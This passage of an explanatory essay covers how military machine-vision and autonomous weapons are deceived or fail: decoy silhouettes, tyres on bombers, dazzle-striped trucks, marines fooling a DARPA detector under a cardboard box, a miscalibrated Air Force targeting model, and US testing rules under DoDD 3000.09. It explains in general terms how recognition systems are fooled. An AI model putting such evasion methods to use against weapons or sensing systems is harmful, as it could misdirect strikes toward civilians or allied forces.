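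It is less clear whom the paintings are meant to mislead. The Aviationist's *Russian Helicopters Land On Painted Decoy Fighter Silhouettes Undermining Deception Attempt* (2024) says they target Ukrainian drones that recognise aircraft shapes with basic cameras, and that the tactic has probably prevented some attacks. The British ministry said that Russia was probably trying to hide its true aircraft numbers from Ukraine's "intelligence picture". That would include people studying satellite photographs, and the ministry's statement doesn't mention software. The ministry also noted that Russian helicopters regularly land on the silhouettes, which reveals the deception to anyone watching the airfield.

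Software could reject such paintings if it checked for height. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a bomber's tail 12 metres high casts a 12-metre shadow. A painted shadow would point the right way for only a short part of the day. Motion parallax also reveals height. If a drone 500 metres up moves 100 metres sideways, and its camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the ground shifts by 200 pixels in the image and the top of a real tail by about 205. A cheap drone that compares single frames with stored outlines would miss both clues.

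Tyres placed on real aircraft, if they are meant to fool software at all, have the opposite purpose of making the aircraft harder to recognise. Observers first saw them in autumn 2023 on Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at the Engels-2 base, about 300 miles (480 km) from Ukraine. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, later said that if someone lays tyres on the wings of a plane, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

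The headline of The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presents this explanation as confirmed by the US military. But Moore called the practice a "classic unclassified example", and she isn't quoted describing a particular weapon that missed a particular bomber. Business Insider reports that other observers thought the tyres might be physical shields, and RBC-Ukraine adds that they may make aircraft less visible at night.

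RBC-Ukraine also reports that somebody painted silhouettes of Tu-95s at Engels, one of them with painted tyres. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that tyres defeat recognition software, because painted tyres would make the decoy less likely to draw a drone. The painter may have meant to fool a human analyst, who would expect a real bomber at Engels to have tyres on it. No public evidence shows that either the silhouettes or the tyres have deceived a machine.

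Russian forces have since painted trucks in bold stripes, like the "dazzle" patterns on ships in the First World War. UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) explains that the aim is to stop AI models from recognising the trucks. Todd Humphreys, who works at the laboratory, says training data is unlikely to include striped trucks. That advantage may be brief, because engineers can add stripes to existing pictures of trucks and retrain the model. The Russians can then change the pattern. Stripes may also make a truck easier for a person to notice, and people still fly most of these drones remotely.

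### Marines under a cardboard box

A better-documented deception took place in a US military test. In his book *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes a person detector developed under Squad X, a programme of the research agency DARPA. A team of marines spent six days helping engineers train the detector, then tried to fool it.

Eight marines tried to reach and touch a DARPA robot in the middle of a roundabout without being detected. Business Insider reports that two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, giggling all the way, and another walked behind branches from a fir tree. According to HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*, the engineers had trained the software to detect people walking, and the marines defeated it easily.

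If the story is accurate, the marines deceived the robot, but the evidence is an anecdote about an informal test. Scharre heard it from a man identified only as "Phil" in the published extract. Even if the eight attempts had been independent, eight successes would be compatible with a detector that catches almost a third of such attempts. It would also help to know how reliably the robot detected marines who walked up normally that day.

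A simple motion detector would have reported the box, but it would also have reported every passing dog and carrier bag. The engineers presumably chose a person detector to avoid those false alarms. The marines exploited that choice after six days of watching how the robot behaved. An enemy wouldn't usually get to watch one for that long unless they captured it.

### High confidence in a wrong answer

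Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports on a test, described in 2021 by Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force, in which nobody was trying to hide anything. An experimental model performed well on data from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When the Air Force switched to a sensor used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead, the model was right about 25% of the time, while its confidence scores implied about 90% accuracy.

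The 25% came from a test with a changed sensor and angle, though Military Times describes it as accuracy "in real conditions", which could suggest a combat result. Simpson also didn't define accuracy in the published remarks. The figure could mean that the model found only a quarter of the missiles, in which case three-quarters would have survived. It could also mean that only a quarter of the model's reports were correct, in which case a force that acted on all of them would have aimed three of every four strikes at something else.

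A higher threshold wouldn't necessarily help, because the wrong answers had high scores too. Engineers can correct misleading scores by comparing them with known answers, so that a score of 0.9 might be relabelled as a 25% chance. But this requires labelled examples from the new sensor, and a lack of suitable examples caused the problem in the first place. The Air Force could check the scores in this test because it knew where the missiles were, but with an unfamiliar target in wartime it might have only the 90% figure.

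The Soviet Union's missile-warning system had a similar failure on 26 September 1983. Its satellites, which detected launches by the heat of missile exhaust, mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for the launch of five American missiles. The system rated the warning as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, that the system was new, and that ground radar had detected nothing. The lack of a radar detection was weak evidence at first, because the radar couldn't detect missiles until they rose above the horizon.

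The error involved no learned model or deliberate deception. Petrov recognised it partly because starting a nuclear war with only five missiles made little sense, a strategic judgement that didn't come from the sensor data. He also resisted the usual tendency to trust an alert, but it is unwise to rely on operators doing so, since by his own account he wasn't certain he was right.

### What US rules require of testing

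The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is the main American policy on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets an operator has chosen. Both must go through realistic testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that they will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Weapons that use AI must also resist spoofing. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the limits its commander intended, it must stop or get more input from the operator.

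These rules cover disguises. The original 2012 directive listed decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, notes that the 2023 version repeats this list.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. A modified weapon needs new approval if the enemy's expected countermeasures have changed so much that the earlier review no longer covers them. Officials must also watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more tests. A model tested only on plain trucks, for example, could plausibly need more tests if it encounters striped ones. Some weapons, including semi-autonomous ones and supervised defences against attacks on bases and ships,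 are exempt from senior review but must still meet the testing rules.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. Scharre (2023) notes that the 2012 version required testing to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, and calls the current wording, "sufficient confidence", a softer requirement. The softer requirement is also more realistic, because no finite number of tests can guarantee performance against disguises that nobody has invented yet. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than 1% of launchers in a particular disguise, testers would need 299 independent trials without a miss, and another 299 for each additional disguise.

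In June 2026, the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an updated directive within 90 days and a review every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no new text appears to be public. Annual reviews could help the testing rules keep up with new countermeasures. But Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned in a letter to the defence secretary that a rushed update could shorten testing and weaken safeguards against manipulation.

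He also warns in his letter that an enemy might deliberately cause an American weapon to hit civilians or allied troops, so that the country hosting US forces restricts or expels them. To do this, the enemy would need to make a harmless object look like a target, and more recognisable targets would be easier to imitate.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive's definition of a weapon should cover the software that selects targets as well as the drone or missile that hits them. Just Security also calls for tighter definitions, though not a complete overhaul. The directive exempts systems that aren't weapons, so software that wrongly lists a painted bomber as a target for a human commander might avoid the directive's tests, even though its mistake could lead to a missile launch.

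A revised targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, and says future wars may require completely autonomous systems, according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that current AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself.

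Written rules are also weak evidence of what programmes do in practice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey measured compliance with a separate 2021 memo on responsible AI, and some projects were at an early stage, so it doesn't show that any weapon violated the directive. But without monitoring, a model could keep failing against a new disguise long after its original tests.

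Under a new programme, the Pentagon plans to use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which autonomous weapons to buy in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Exercises can test the weapons against disguises, such as marines hiding under cardboard boxes. Combat performance is harder to score, because a weapon that destroys decoys may look successful until somebody checks what it hit.

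### Whether machines would err less than soldiers

Organisations that want limits or a ban see such failures as a reason to keep a person in control of each attack. Their case has some support from combat. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as a missile aimed at radar sites. The software followed written rules instead of learning from examples, so the error isn't evidence about neural networks in particular. But it does show that having a person nearby isn't enough, because the battery's crew had very little time to question the label.

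The strongest evidence on the other side is that soldiers also make terrible identification errors. In July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, because they believed it was a fighter descending to attack. The ship's system had correctly recorded the plane climbing, but the crew misread the data under pressure, the reverse of what happened to Petrov.

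Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues that a robot needn't fire early to protect itself and can't act out of fear or revenge. He has cited a US Army survey from Iraq in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. The survey is good evidence that soldiers misbehave, but it doesn't show how often they mistake civilians for fighters or whether software would do better.

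CSIS argues on more practical grounds that the United States should learn how autonomous drones fail before a war forces it to use them. Jamming can cut a drone off from its operator, which gives armies a strong reason to let it continue alone. The paper's evidence of urgency is mixed, since it says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. It gives no error rates for either machines or soldiers. Ukrainian drone companies told Military Times that they always leave the final strike decision to an operator, partly to protect civilians. That claim obviously serves their interests, but few others have as much combat experience.

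Software with a lower average error rate than soldiers could still make more mistakes. Suppose soldiers hit the wrong target in 2% of strikes and software does so in 1%. Over 1,000 strikes, software would make 10 mistakes instead of 20. But if cheap autonomous weapons led an army to carry out 3,000 strikes, the total would be 30. And if an enemy found a disguise that raised the software's error rate to 50%, every weapon with the same model would share the weakness, and 1,000 strikes could produce 500 mistakes before anyone retrained it. Soldiers can all fall for the same trick too, but they can warn each other about it by radio.

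A useful trial would give soldiers and software the same images and the same few seconds to decide, while a separate team invented disguises that neither had encountered. It would also have to include civilians and their vehicles, since a test of only enemy equipment can't measure how often either would fire at the wrong people. No such comparison appears to be public. The software's advantage is easier to believe for some uses, such as intercepting a missile that will hit a ship in seconds. A person walking near a military truck is much harder to classify, because whether that person is a lawful target may depend on what they are doing there rather than how they look.
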